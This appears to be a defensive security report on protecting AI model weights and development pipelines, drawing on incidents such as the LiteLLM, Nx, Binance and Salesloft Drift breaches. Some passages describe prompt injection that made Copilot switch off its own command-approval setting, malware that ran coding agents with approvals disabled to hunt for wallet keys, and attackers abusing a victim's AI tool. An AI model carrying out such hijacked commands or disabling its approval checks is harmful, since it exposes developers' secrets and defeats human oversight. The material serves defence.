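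The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it at 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

| How the attacker copies 1 terabyte | Time |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, no effective limit | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| Two routes, each with that limit | 4.6 days |
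| One route, weights reduced to a quarter of their size | 2.3 days |
| Two routes and reduced weights | 1.2 days |
| 100 machines, each with its own 10-megabit limit | 2.2 hours |

Ordinary compression doesn't shrink weights much, but an attacker can round them, for example from 16 bits to 4, and accept a somewhat worse model. As the last row shows, limiting how much data each machine can send out does little in a large cluster, so the company must limit the total that leaves the cluster.

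The limit mainly gives the defenders time. If they notice the transfer after one day, the attacker has 108 gigabytes, about 11% of the file, which is of little use without the rest. If nobody looks at the traffic, the attacker has the whole file in nine days. An attacker who used only a twentieth of the allowance to avoid notice would need 185 days, and by then the company may have a better model.

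Smaller files get much less protection. A model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits each is 16 gigabytes and would take under four hours to transfer out at the same speed. The 240-gigabyte archive from the ShadowRay case would take 2.2 days.

A tight limit on outbound traffic is also easier to set on a training cluster than on a busy public service. A service that sends 1,000 two-kilobyte answers each second already uses 16 megabits per second. The company could let answers leave only through a gateway that checks their format and size, and block all other routes from the machines that hold weights. The limit must also cover the model store, because if the weights are in cloud storage, an attacker with a key can download them from the provider without passing through the cluster's network.

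### RAND's security levels and the labs' commitments

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
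| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

This scale is useful for ranking exposure because the attackers become more selective towards the top. The ShadowRay attackers scanned the internet and compromised whatever systems responded, so removing the public address would have stopped them. A state that wants a particular model will look for a way in through an employee, a supplier or a machine in the data centre. Nevo and colleagues advise labs to keep all copies of the weights in a few controlled systems and to reduce the number of people with access. They considered level 5 unachievable without help from governments' security agencies.

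Developers have since used similar scales in their own policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, recommends roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting outgoing bandwidth, which works by the arithmetic above. The standard was designed to protect against non-state attackers and did not cover sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic was not promising RAND's level 4.

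The companies wrote these descriptions themselves. A published list of controls helps outsiders less than a test would, because one forgotten route out of the cluster can let data bypass the bandwidth limit.

### When low exposure should not mean low priority

In the earlier ranking example, the closed training cluster came second to last, with a 2% yearly chance of compromise and a loss of 100 units. That was reasonable for a company whose models are useful but replaceable. If a lab instead values the loss of an unreleased model at 10,000 units, even a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise gives a risk of 10, more than the public gateway's 6.6.

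Nobody can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance, yet the risk would be 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. For a component whose loss would be very large and permanent, a fixed minimum standard is better than a place in the ranking. The lab could require that no single person may copy the weights, that no job can reach the internet directly, and that someone outside the team tests both rules every quarter, whatever else is on the list.

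Most internal clusters don't need this. The work can wait on a cluster that runs downloaded models on public data, with no shared storage and no cloud credentials, once its owner has confirmed that outsiders and ordinary laptops can't reach it. The worst likely result is then a large computing bill.

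## How attackers get into AI development environments

Attackers can reach an internal cluster through a developer's laptop, which looks safe in an external scan because it usually accepts no connections. Developers install packages, open repositories and load model files from strangers, and all three can run code on the laptop.

A developer's laptop often holds cloud keys, tokens for code repositories and logged-in browser sessions. A build system may hold the credentials for publishing the company's software, which an attacker can use to get into production or into the systems of the company's customers.

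### Notebook servers without a login

A notebook server runs whatever code its users type, so an attacker who can open one without logging in can run code on it without exploiting a software flaw. Jupyter, the most common notebook software, by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on and requires a token. Developers turn these protections off to work from a second machine, as they do on model servers.

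In 2022 researchers at the security company Aqua recorded an attack on a decoy notebook server. The attacker opened a terminal through the notebook and wrote a short Python program that encrypted the server's files and then deleted itself.

An attacker who gets in this way controls the machine running the notebook, which in AI work often has GPUs, and gains access to its datasets and any cloud role attached to it. If the company runs its notebooks on a shared cluster, the attacker is already on the internal network.

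### Model files that run code

Some model files contain executable instructions as well as weights. Python's pickle format, which many models still use, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and one of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading the file carries out the instructions, so a researcher who only wants to test a model can run an attacker's program before the model produces any output.

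In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two such models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Each file opened a connection that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The files were broken after the malicious part, but Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so it ran the attacker's code before reporting an error. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either file as unsafe.

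Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default allowed only a restricted set of instructions when it loads a pickle file, but users can turn this restriction off, and other programs still load pickle files without it. A malicious file gives the attacker control of whichever machine loads it. That may be a laptop during testing and later a production server, if the team deploys the model.

### Coding agents and the repositories they read

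A coding agent reads a project's files before it changes them, and many agents treat certain files in a repository as standing instructions. Opening a stranger's project with an agent therefore lets the stranger attempt prompt injection through those files.

In 2025, Johann Rehberger showed how malicious text in source code could give an attacker control of a developer's laptop. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, normally asked the developer before running a command, but this requirement depended on a settings file inside the project that Copilot could edit. The malicious text could make Copilot edit the file to switch off approval and then run the attacker's commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, that August.

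After such an attack, the attacker can do what the developer can do on that laptop. If the agent runs in a build system, as Cline's issue agent did, the attacker controls the build job and can access whatever secrets or caches that job can reach.

An agent may also bring in malicious code without following hidden instructions. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a code change, co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that added a malicious npm package to an autonomous trading program. The malware, which the entry links to the North Korean group Famous Chollima, gave attackers access to users' crypto wallets. The co-author label shows that a developer used the model, but not who chose the package or whether a person working alone would have avoided it.

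### Poisoned packages that spread

Most malicious packages are new ones that attackers hope somebody will install by mistake. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) distinguishes these malicious packages from malware that attackers insert into widely used packages. Attackers need a publishing credential to insert the malware, which can then steal more of these credentials from developers who install it.

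The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, began in August 2025 with an automated workflow in its GitHub repository. The workflow put the titles of proposed changes into a system command. An attacker wrote a title containing their own command, which eventually gave them Nx's npm token. They used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for just over five hours.

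Installing one of the malicious packages started a script that searched the computer for secrets. The script also checked whether the developer had the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If so, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain cryptocurrency wallets or keys. Some of the agents refused. The script then published what it had found in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

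Wiz counted about 1,700 affected users and more than 2,000 distinct secrets. In a second phase, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make about 6,700 private repositories public. One publishing token had thus given the attackers access to tokens for many other organisations.

Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, searched each infected machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it automatically added itself to other packages the token's owner maintained and published them. Developers who installed those packages could then infect their own packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second version in November left stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories, by Wiz's count.

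A worm like this grows if each infected package infects more than one other on average. Suppose ten package maintainers install each infected package, a fifth of them have a usable token, and each of those maintains three other packages. Each infected package then infects 10 × 0.2 × 3 = 6 more, so a single package leads to 216 new infections in the third round if nothing slows the worm down. These numbers are invented, and real growth slows as registries remove infected packages and the worm keeps reaching the same maintainers.

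### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March 2026

The compromise of LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy whenever they built a new version. On 19 March, according to Akamai, the criminal group TeamPCP distributed a malicious version of the scanner using an access token that someone had stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository.

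JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build script always installed the latest version of the Trivy scanner, so it fetched the malicious version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that all build steps shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries as permanent secrets. The malicious Trivy could therefore read these credentials, even though scanning didn't require them.

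At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. A second malicious version, 1.82.8, followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360. The first had its malicious code in the gateway program. The second added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code also ran in programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

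LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the code looked for:

- environment variables and database passwords
- SSH keys
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds
- Kubernetes tokens

It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

A programming mistake in the start-up file in 1.82.8 made Python processes multiply until they crashed a computer at FutureSearch, which led its researchers to find the malware at 11:48. Within an hour, the attackers were flooding the public discussion of the malware with spam, and they used hijacked maintainer accounts to close the discussion as "not planned".

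LiteLLM says that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, the step that blocks further downloads. The longer figure is much more credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report from a user only 79 minutes after the upload. (Integrity360's timeline makes it almost three hours.)

The bad versions received more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 a minute for LiteLLM in a normal week. PyPI infers that 40–50% of installations don't pin a specific version, so they fetch the newest one. The number of affected machines is unknown, because a build system may download the same package many times a day.

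Many victims may not have known they used LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists several frameworks that could install it indirectly, including MLflow, CrewAI and DSPy. The official container image was safe because it used pinned versions. LiteLLM's hosted service was also safe.

### Who lost data in the March attack

The best-known victim is Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). According to unconfirmed reports, the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor says it was one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

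Larger numbers followed in August, when the security company CloudSEK estimated that there were more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, according to *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026). SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as captured files, a very different unit, since one pipeline can produce many files. Another company, StepSecurity, counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations in the same disclosure (Corgea, 2026).

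Most of these organisations did not lose their secrets through LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that 95% of them were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out, which leaves about 125 that first appeared afterwards. The malicious Trivy had already been collecting secrets for five days when those LiteLLM versions came out. Mercor's figure of "thousands" could still be right, because data from build pipelines would probably miss developers who installed LiteLLM on their laptops.

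TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some of the stolen credentials outlasted the packages and still worked nearly five months later. The credentials also helped the attackers continue. On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack, malicious versions of telnyx, a telephone software package, appeared on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs treats both attacks as part of one campaign that had already reached Trivy, npm and the security company Checkmarx.

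### A committed key and the October release

Developers sometimes save a key in a configuration file and then commit the file, which adds it to the repository's history. Deleting the key from the file later can leave the old version in that history, and it doesn't help if someone has already copied the key.

LiteLLM's developers leaked a master key in May and failed to revoke it. By October an attacker had used it to get the GitHub token of the organisation's owner. Wang explains that GitHub issues this type of token after the second login check, so it did not ask for another proof of identity before sensitive changes. The attacker got the tokens of two more engineers by adding code to internal repositories that made build jobs expose their secrets.

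The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. Required approvals blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable them. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, so the attacker used one stolen token to start one and another to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

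| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker published them | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Safe | Malicious until 14:20 UTC |

After March, LiteLLM began signing its container images so that users could verify where they came from. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official system built and signed the October version. A valid signature would therefore have given users false confidence.

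The October malware searched more widely than the March version. It took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI developer tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database, and it requested the machine's credentials from the cloud metadata service. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that it also installed a backdoor that ran whenever Python started.

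*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz, which also supplied the download count, identified this as LLMjacking. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but nobody has identified the October attacker.

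### Sham interviews and the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after targeting its engineers for months. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group and that North Korea denies the accusation. The public account of the break-in comes from Binance, and no outsider has confirmed the details.

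The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced the laptop and changed the engineer's credentials. The attackers kept only information, but it was useful because it showed who worked on the wallets.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a real job-hunting platform. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the two interviews that followed. In the first, a supposed HR representative shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to gain the engineer's trust. Near the end of the second, held in a chat app, the interviewer told the engineer to download a repository onto his work computer for an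 "assignment". Code in the repository ran during set-up and replaced part of a development tool with a version that took the attackers' commands. Security software on the machine did not detect it, leaving the attackers in control of a working laptop inside Binance.

On 20 October they used that laptop and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, one of whom they had first compromised in June. That engineer's new machine held a token for deploying containers. Nine days later, the attackers logged in to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen token to deploy a container and ran a script that started the theft. Five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent 233.46 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Other transfers continued for almost four hours.

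Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames vibe coding, or having an AI model write software from loose descriptions. The June engineer was setting up an AI coding tool, but the malicious program he installed was the tampered Homebrew, which the attackers could have advertised to any developer. The laptop they used to get further came from the job interview.

The attackers' use of Binance's own AI tool is a better reason to count this as an AI incident. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says none of the other steps required a model. He calls it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. The published accounts don't explain how the tool gave access to the other computers. The attackers may have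 tricked a model or used rights the tool already had. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation.

Segal also thinks this kind of deception can stay hidden because an engineer who suspects that an assignment was malicious can report it only by admitting to using a company laptop to interview elsewhere. He has no evidence that this delayed a report at Binance, where the attackers had access to the engineer's computer for weeks before they used the AI tool.

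## Controls that keep a development compromise out of production

Binance's attackers reached production with a deployment token from an engineer's computer. A company can't prevent every compromise of a laptop or code repository, but it can keep credentials that give access to production out of both. The 2025 breach of Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a useful case because investigators have published most of the attackers' route from a code repository to the records of many other companies.

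### The Salesloft Drift breach, hop by hop

The Record notes that Salesloft had bought Drift the year before. Companies put Drift's chatbot on their websites and usually connect it to Salesforce or other systems that hold their customer records. Drift made these connections with OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on a company's behalf without a password. Anyone who copied a company's token could read whatever that company had allowed Drift to read.

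Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which dates the attacker's first activity in Salesloft's GitHub account to 22 March 2025. The attacker used personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user. By June the attacker had downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, the automated jobs that GitHub runs for a project. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got in. Mandiant's later findings include the use of the tokens but not how the attacker obtained them.

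Short-lived credentials that work only from the company's own devices would have blocked this step, because the attacker connected through Tor and other services that hide a user's IP address. Salesloft has since abolished personal access tokens and outside collaborators on GitHub. An alert about the new guest user would also have warned the company at least five weeks before the theft of customer data began on 8 August.

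The attacker moved from GitHub into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft kept its AWS deployment secrets in GitHub, which made the AWS account only as secure as GitHub. Salesloft hasn't confirmed this, but it fits Mandiant's finding that the attacker listed secrets and stole some from environment variables. If SpecterOps is right, issuing separate credentials for each job would have blocked this move, provided AWS gave them only to reviewed workflows. Otherwise, the attacker could have written a workflow to request one.

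Inside AWS, the attacker copied the OAuth tokens. A token broker would have prevented this. The broker is a small service in a separate cloud account that holds the tokens and contacts customers' systems itself, so the chat application never receives them. An attacker who controlled the application could still have requested records through the broker, but the broker could have limited the number of requests.

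*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to count and then export records from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Customers could have blocked this use of the tokens by accepting them only from Drift's own IP addresses. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and the attacker's came from elsewhere.

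After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support records often contain such secrets because customers paste them into requests for help. If a company removes secrets from its support records and replaces any it finds, an attacker who steals the records gets no working credentials for another break-in.

The damage to each customer depended on what it had connected. Sophos used Drift without a direct link to Salesforce, which it says greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). Elastic found that its Salesforce system was unaffected but one email account was exposed through a separate Drift Email connection. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Customers who had connected other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, and could do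 so quickly only if they had a list of them.

### Separating development from production

A separate cloud account for production is a stronger boundary than a separate folder or project label in a shared account. Each account has its own permissions, so a role in the development account can do nothing in production unless someone grants it access. An attacker who steals an administrator login that controls both accounts can access both, so the people who run production should have a second identity for that work, with a hardware token and sessions that end after about an hour.

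Development environments should contain no production credentials or real customer records. These usually get there by accident, when a developer copies a database to reproduce a bug or downloads a crash report that includes a customer's message and the server's keys. Tools that remove secrets and personal details from reports before they leave production prevent much of this. For ordinary testing, invented records are usually good enough.

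Build jobs need to publish their results, and short-lived credentials let them do so without a stored secret. When a job starts, the build system gives it a signed statement naming the repository, branch and workflow. The cloud provider checks the statement against a rule and returns a credential that might last 15 minutes. Anyone who steals the credential has little time to use it, but an attacker who can start approved jobs gets a new one each time. The rule must therefore specify the exact branch and workflow, and a second person must review changes to either.

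Production shouldn't accept connections from development networks. Developers can instead put a finished release in a store, and a deployment service inside production can collect it from there. Developers' laptops then need no network path to production and no deployment token. In an emergency, staff can connect through a separate, closely monitored machine.

### Building and promoting software and models

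An isolated build machine starts empty, runs one job and is then deleted, so malicious code from one job can't stay on the machine for the next. It should share no writable cache with jobs that outsiders can start, because a shared cache was the weakness in Cline's build system. It should also hold only the credentials its own step needs. If LiteLLM had run each build step in a separate environment, the malicious scanner in its build would have had no access to publishing keys.

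Signing lets production check that a file came from the build system and that nobody has changed it since. The build service computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a key that developers can't read. Production recomputes the hash and loads the file only if it matches the signed one.

The signed set for a model should include the weights, the settings and any code needed to load them. The team should test the exact files it signs and convert pickle files to a format that holds only numbers. Models should move in one direction, from training to testing to production, and a second person should approve the move to production.

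A signature shows where a file came from but not that it is safe, and LiteLLM's malicious October release had a valid signature. A model trained on poisoned data would also be signed, so the review must also test the model's behaviour. The approval rule should be enforced in a system that repository owners can't change. Otherwise an attacker with an owner's token can switch it off, as happened at LiteLLM.

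Waiting before installing new package versions is one of the easiest controls. The malicious LiteLLM, Nx and Cline releases were all gone within about eight hours, so a company that waited 24 hours would have avoided them. A week would be safer, because the attackers distributed the malicious Trivy scanner five days before they published the poisoned LiteLLM versions. But a quieter attack could go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable delay, and these releases disappeared quickly partly because other users installed them and noticed something wrong.

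Delaying new releases also conflicts with fast patching, because an internet-facing gateway can't safely wait a week to close a known flaw. The company can exempt security fixes from the delay if someone first compares the new version with the old one. This check is needed because an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

### Containing and noticing an intruder

A coding agent should run in a sandbox that contains the project and nothing else from the developer's computer, especially not keys or logged-in browser sessions. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package can reach only the project files. It can still alter the project's code, so someone has to review the agent's changes before they enter the main repository.

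Outbound traffic is easier to restrict on build machines than on laptops, because a build machine needs to reach only a few known destinations, while a developer visits new sites every day. A company can block all outbound connections from its build machines except those to an internal package store. On laptops, it can mainly look for unusually large uploads.

Central logs should go to a separate account where developers and build jobs can add entries but not delete them. The attacker who compromised Drift deleted the records of their query jobs in customers' Salesforce systems, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still find out what the attacker had taken.

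Decoy credentials, the fake keys with alerts that researchers put on honeypots, also work on a company's own machines. Suppose a laptop holds six real keys and four decoys, and a thief who can't tell them apart tries three at random. The chance that all three are real is

6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6,

so the company gets an alert five times out of six. A thief who tests every key, as automated tools often do, always sets one off. Decoys cost little and rarely give false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. They don't stop the theft, so somebody has to be available to respond.

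### Tests for each control

| Control | Test |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts and identities | Log in as an ordinary developer and try to list production's machines and files |
| No production credentials or customer data in development | Scan laptops, notebooks and the full history of repositories; add a fake customer to production and search for it in development a month later |
| Credentials issued per job | Copy one from a finished job and try it elsewhere; request one from an unreviewed branch |
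| No network path to production | Try to connect from a laptop and from inside a build job |
| Isolated build machines | Have one job leave a harmless file and check whether the next job can find it |
| Signed, one-way promotion | Change one byte of a test model and try to deploy it; have a repository owner try to release without approval |
| Delayed packages | Request a version published that morning |
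| Sandboxed coding agents | Ask an agent to open a marked file outside its project |
| Egress control | Send a harmless file to an address that isn't on the list, then to a private account on a site that is |
| Central logs | Delete a local log and look for the central copy |
| Decoy credentials | Use one and time the response |

These tests should run again after any large change, because people add exceptions. A network rule added for an afternoon of debugging may still be in place a year later.

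### What to do first

| When | Team of ten | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Cancel production keys on laptops and in repositories; delay new packages; require a second person for releases; collect logs; plant decoys | List the credentials that can publish, deploy or copy weights, and cancel unused ones; take release keys away from jobs that outsiders can start; collect logs; plant decoys |
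| First quarter | Move production to its own account; issue credentials per job; start each build on a fresh machine; use invented test data; sandbox agents | Require two people for releases and access to weights; open a restricted zone for real data; issue credentials per job for releases; delay packages through an internal store; limit outgoing traffic from machines with weights; sandbox agents |
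| Later | Close the remaining network paths; sign releases and models; restrict outgoing traffic from builds | Extend per-job credentials and fresh build machines to all teams; close network paths one team at a time; sign every model; hire outside testers |

Removing production credentials from developer machines comes first because those credentials make the other boundaries useless. A separate production account, for example, gives no protection while a laptop holds a key to it. Removing such keys is also the quickest way to limit how far an attacker can get from a compromised laptop. In the earlier ranking example, reducing the chance that an attacker moves beyond the developer laptop from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the laptop's risk from 3.15 to 0.45.

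Logging belongs in the first week because nobody can recover events that no system recorded. The attacker in the Drift breach was active for 139 days before the data theft began, so a company that began logging only after it suspected a problem would have missed most of the intrusion.

The lab starts by listing its credentials because it may have thousands, and revoking them all at once could stop training jobs that nobody knew depended on them. For the same reason, it should record which systems connect to each other for a few weeks before blocking any network paths. A team of ten can usually ask everyone in one meeting what they depend on and make the change that afternoon.

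Signing comes late because it adds little until the build system is trustworthy. An attacker who controls the build system can get valid signatures for malicious files, and staff may trust those files more as a result. A lab that distributes models to other companies should adopt signing earlier, because its customers have no other good way to detect a file altered after release.

The small team should use hosted services for most of this. It doesn't have time to run its own package store and build machines, and a neglected build server is another exposed component.

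### Research that needs real data and production weights

Keeping development strictly separate from production is harder for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can test a payment form with invented card numbers, but a researcher who wants to know why a support model misunderstands customers needs their actual messages. The researcher may also need the production weights and so many GPUs that the company can't afford a second set for development. If the rules make this work impossible, people will copy the data to wherever they can use it. Companies can balance separation and access in three ways.

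| Approach | What the researcher gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Masked data | A copy with names, numbers and keys replaced | Free text may still identify people |
| Middle zone | Real data and weights in a restricted environment | An attacker on the researcher's laptop can see what the researcher sees |
| Access through a broker | Results of approved jobs, but no files | Slow for exploratory work, and results can leak data |

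Masking works well for tables, where software can find phone numbers by column. It is much less reliable for messages. "I'm the headteacher who wrote last week about the flooded school" contains no name but could identify one person. Masking also removes details a model may need, such as the way customers write addresses. It suits early experiments and interface tests, but it does not protect model weights.

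A middle zone has its own cloud account, storage and job scheduler. Researchers work in it through a remote screen and can't download files, and its machines have no open internet access. Packages and code enter through a checked store, and results leave only after review. Because the zone contains real data, the company should protect it like production but keep the two separate. To avoid buying a second cluster, the company can move GPU machines between zones if it wipes them and reinstalls their software each time.

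A broker lets a researcher submit a job, such as scoring a model on a set of messages, and returns only the result. It can also limit how much data leaves. If each job may return one megabyte and a researcher may run 100 jobs a day, an attacker using that researcher's account could take 100 megabytes a day. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but the attacker could take 50,000 customer messages of two kilobytes each in one day. A size limit therefore protects large weights very well but does little to protect text data. For text, the broker should return only totals and scores, and a person should check any request for examples.

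Most companies will probably need a mixture. The retailer with the support assistant could use masked messages on laptops and a middle zone for fine-tuning, which may be enough if its model is a modified version of one anyone can download. A lab with valuable unreleased weights has a stronger reason to build a broker, though researchers who study a model's internals will often need the middle zone too.

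NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, advises that a trained model should generally be considered as sensitive as its training data. A model fine-tuned on real messages may repeat parts of them, so moving it from the middle zone to a laptop can undo the separation.

### What NIST and ETSI ask for

The most complete American text is SP 800-218A, which NIST titled *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It has been final since July 2024 and covers making models but not running them. It supplements version 1.1 of NIST's general framework for secure software development. In December 2025, NIST published a draft replacement for version 1.1, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework*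 page, updated on 13 April, still lists version 1.1 as final.

NIST's control overlays for AI, which adapt its large catalogue of security controls to particular uses, are at a much earlier stage. The project's page has been titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since 20 October 2026, following a presidential order requiring federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The page offers a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned a public draft by mid-2026 and the complete series in 2027. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a volume for AI developers would connect the catalogue's controls to SP 800-218A.

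NIST's Cybersecurity AI Profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, is also unfinished. According to its page, NIST is still reviewing comments.

ETSI adopted the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

| Text | Environments | Data | Models |
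|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Separate and protect each one | Sensitive data, including production data, only in approved places | Indirect access to weights; hashes or signatures |
| Overlay outline | Separate test environments; divided systems | Less personal data in testing, training and research | Integrity checks; prevention of data theft |
| AI Profile draft | Agents' access limited to what they need | Protection for stored data | Tested backups of validated versions |
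| EN 304 223 | Dedicated ones for development and tuning, with technical separation | Non-public training data only in training and development | Hashes for components given to others |

ETSI has the firmest wording on separation, stating that developers "shall" create dedicated environments and enforce the separation with technical controls. SP 800-218A makes separating environments a high-priority task, but its AI-specific advice is only to "consider" separating the places where code runs, as far as feasible. SP 800-218A is stricter about model weights, recommending indirect access only and suggesting that companies consider preventing all human access.

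ETSI's rule keeps private training data out of production, while NIST's restricts where production data may go during development. Neither bans real customer data from development, so a company could comply with both by approving an intermediate environment for it. ETSI's rule is awkward if taken literally, because a retailer that trains on its customers' messages also has the originals in production. The rule makes more sense if it covers only the copy prepared for training.

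ETSI says its standard is not designed for academics whose systems will never be deployed. That exclusion doesn't cover a company's research team if its models may later go into a product.

The draft profile is the most specific about agents that run code. NIST suggests restricting code execution, sandboxing it, requiring approval and monitoring, or forbidding it. It also recommends logging AI systems' traffic separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system started an activity.

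Many checklists still cite the advice on deploying AI systems that the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies published in April 2024. That advice was mainly for organisations running AI systems that others had built, and it is now mostly of historical interest. SP 800-218A or EN 304 223 is a better starting point for a company choosing guidance for its development environment.

### How much evidence supports these controls

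The official texts are better evidence of what experts agree on than of whether the controls work. NIST writes that setting priorities in its draft profile is "a subjective exercise" based on field observations, expert judgement or both. Most evidence for the controls comes from individual incidents, after which investigators can see where an attacker stopped or work out what would have stopped them.

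The Salesloft breach offers an unusually good comparison because the same attacker explored both Drift's systems and those of Salesloft's main product, which Salesloft had kept separate. The attacker stole tokens for hundreds of customers from Drift, but Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's application environment and no sign of compromise in the production clouds, staff computers or email. Salesloft's product also connects to customers' Salesforce systems, so it would have been an attractive target.

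This supports separation, but it is one case, reported by the company that suffered the breach. The attacker may have found what they wanted in Drift first.

The case for delaying packages is stronger because it relies on few assumptions beyond when the malicious releases appeared and disappeared. The uncertainty is about undiscovered attacks, which a delay is least likely to stop.

Required approvals have a mixed record, since they blocked LiteLLM's October attacker once but didn't prevent the malicious release. Per-job credentials should, by design, limit the use of stolen secrets. Masking and middle zones have the least direct support here, since none of these incidents tested them.

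None of this supports a precise figure such as the tenfold reduction in the laptop example. A company can get somewhat better evidence about its own systems by having testers try to reach production from an ordinary developer's laptop. If they succeed in four of ten attempts before the controls are added and none of ten afterwards, the controls have probably helped, but the true success rate with them in place could still be as high as about 26%.
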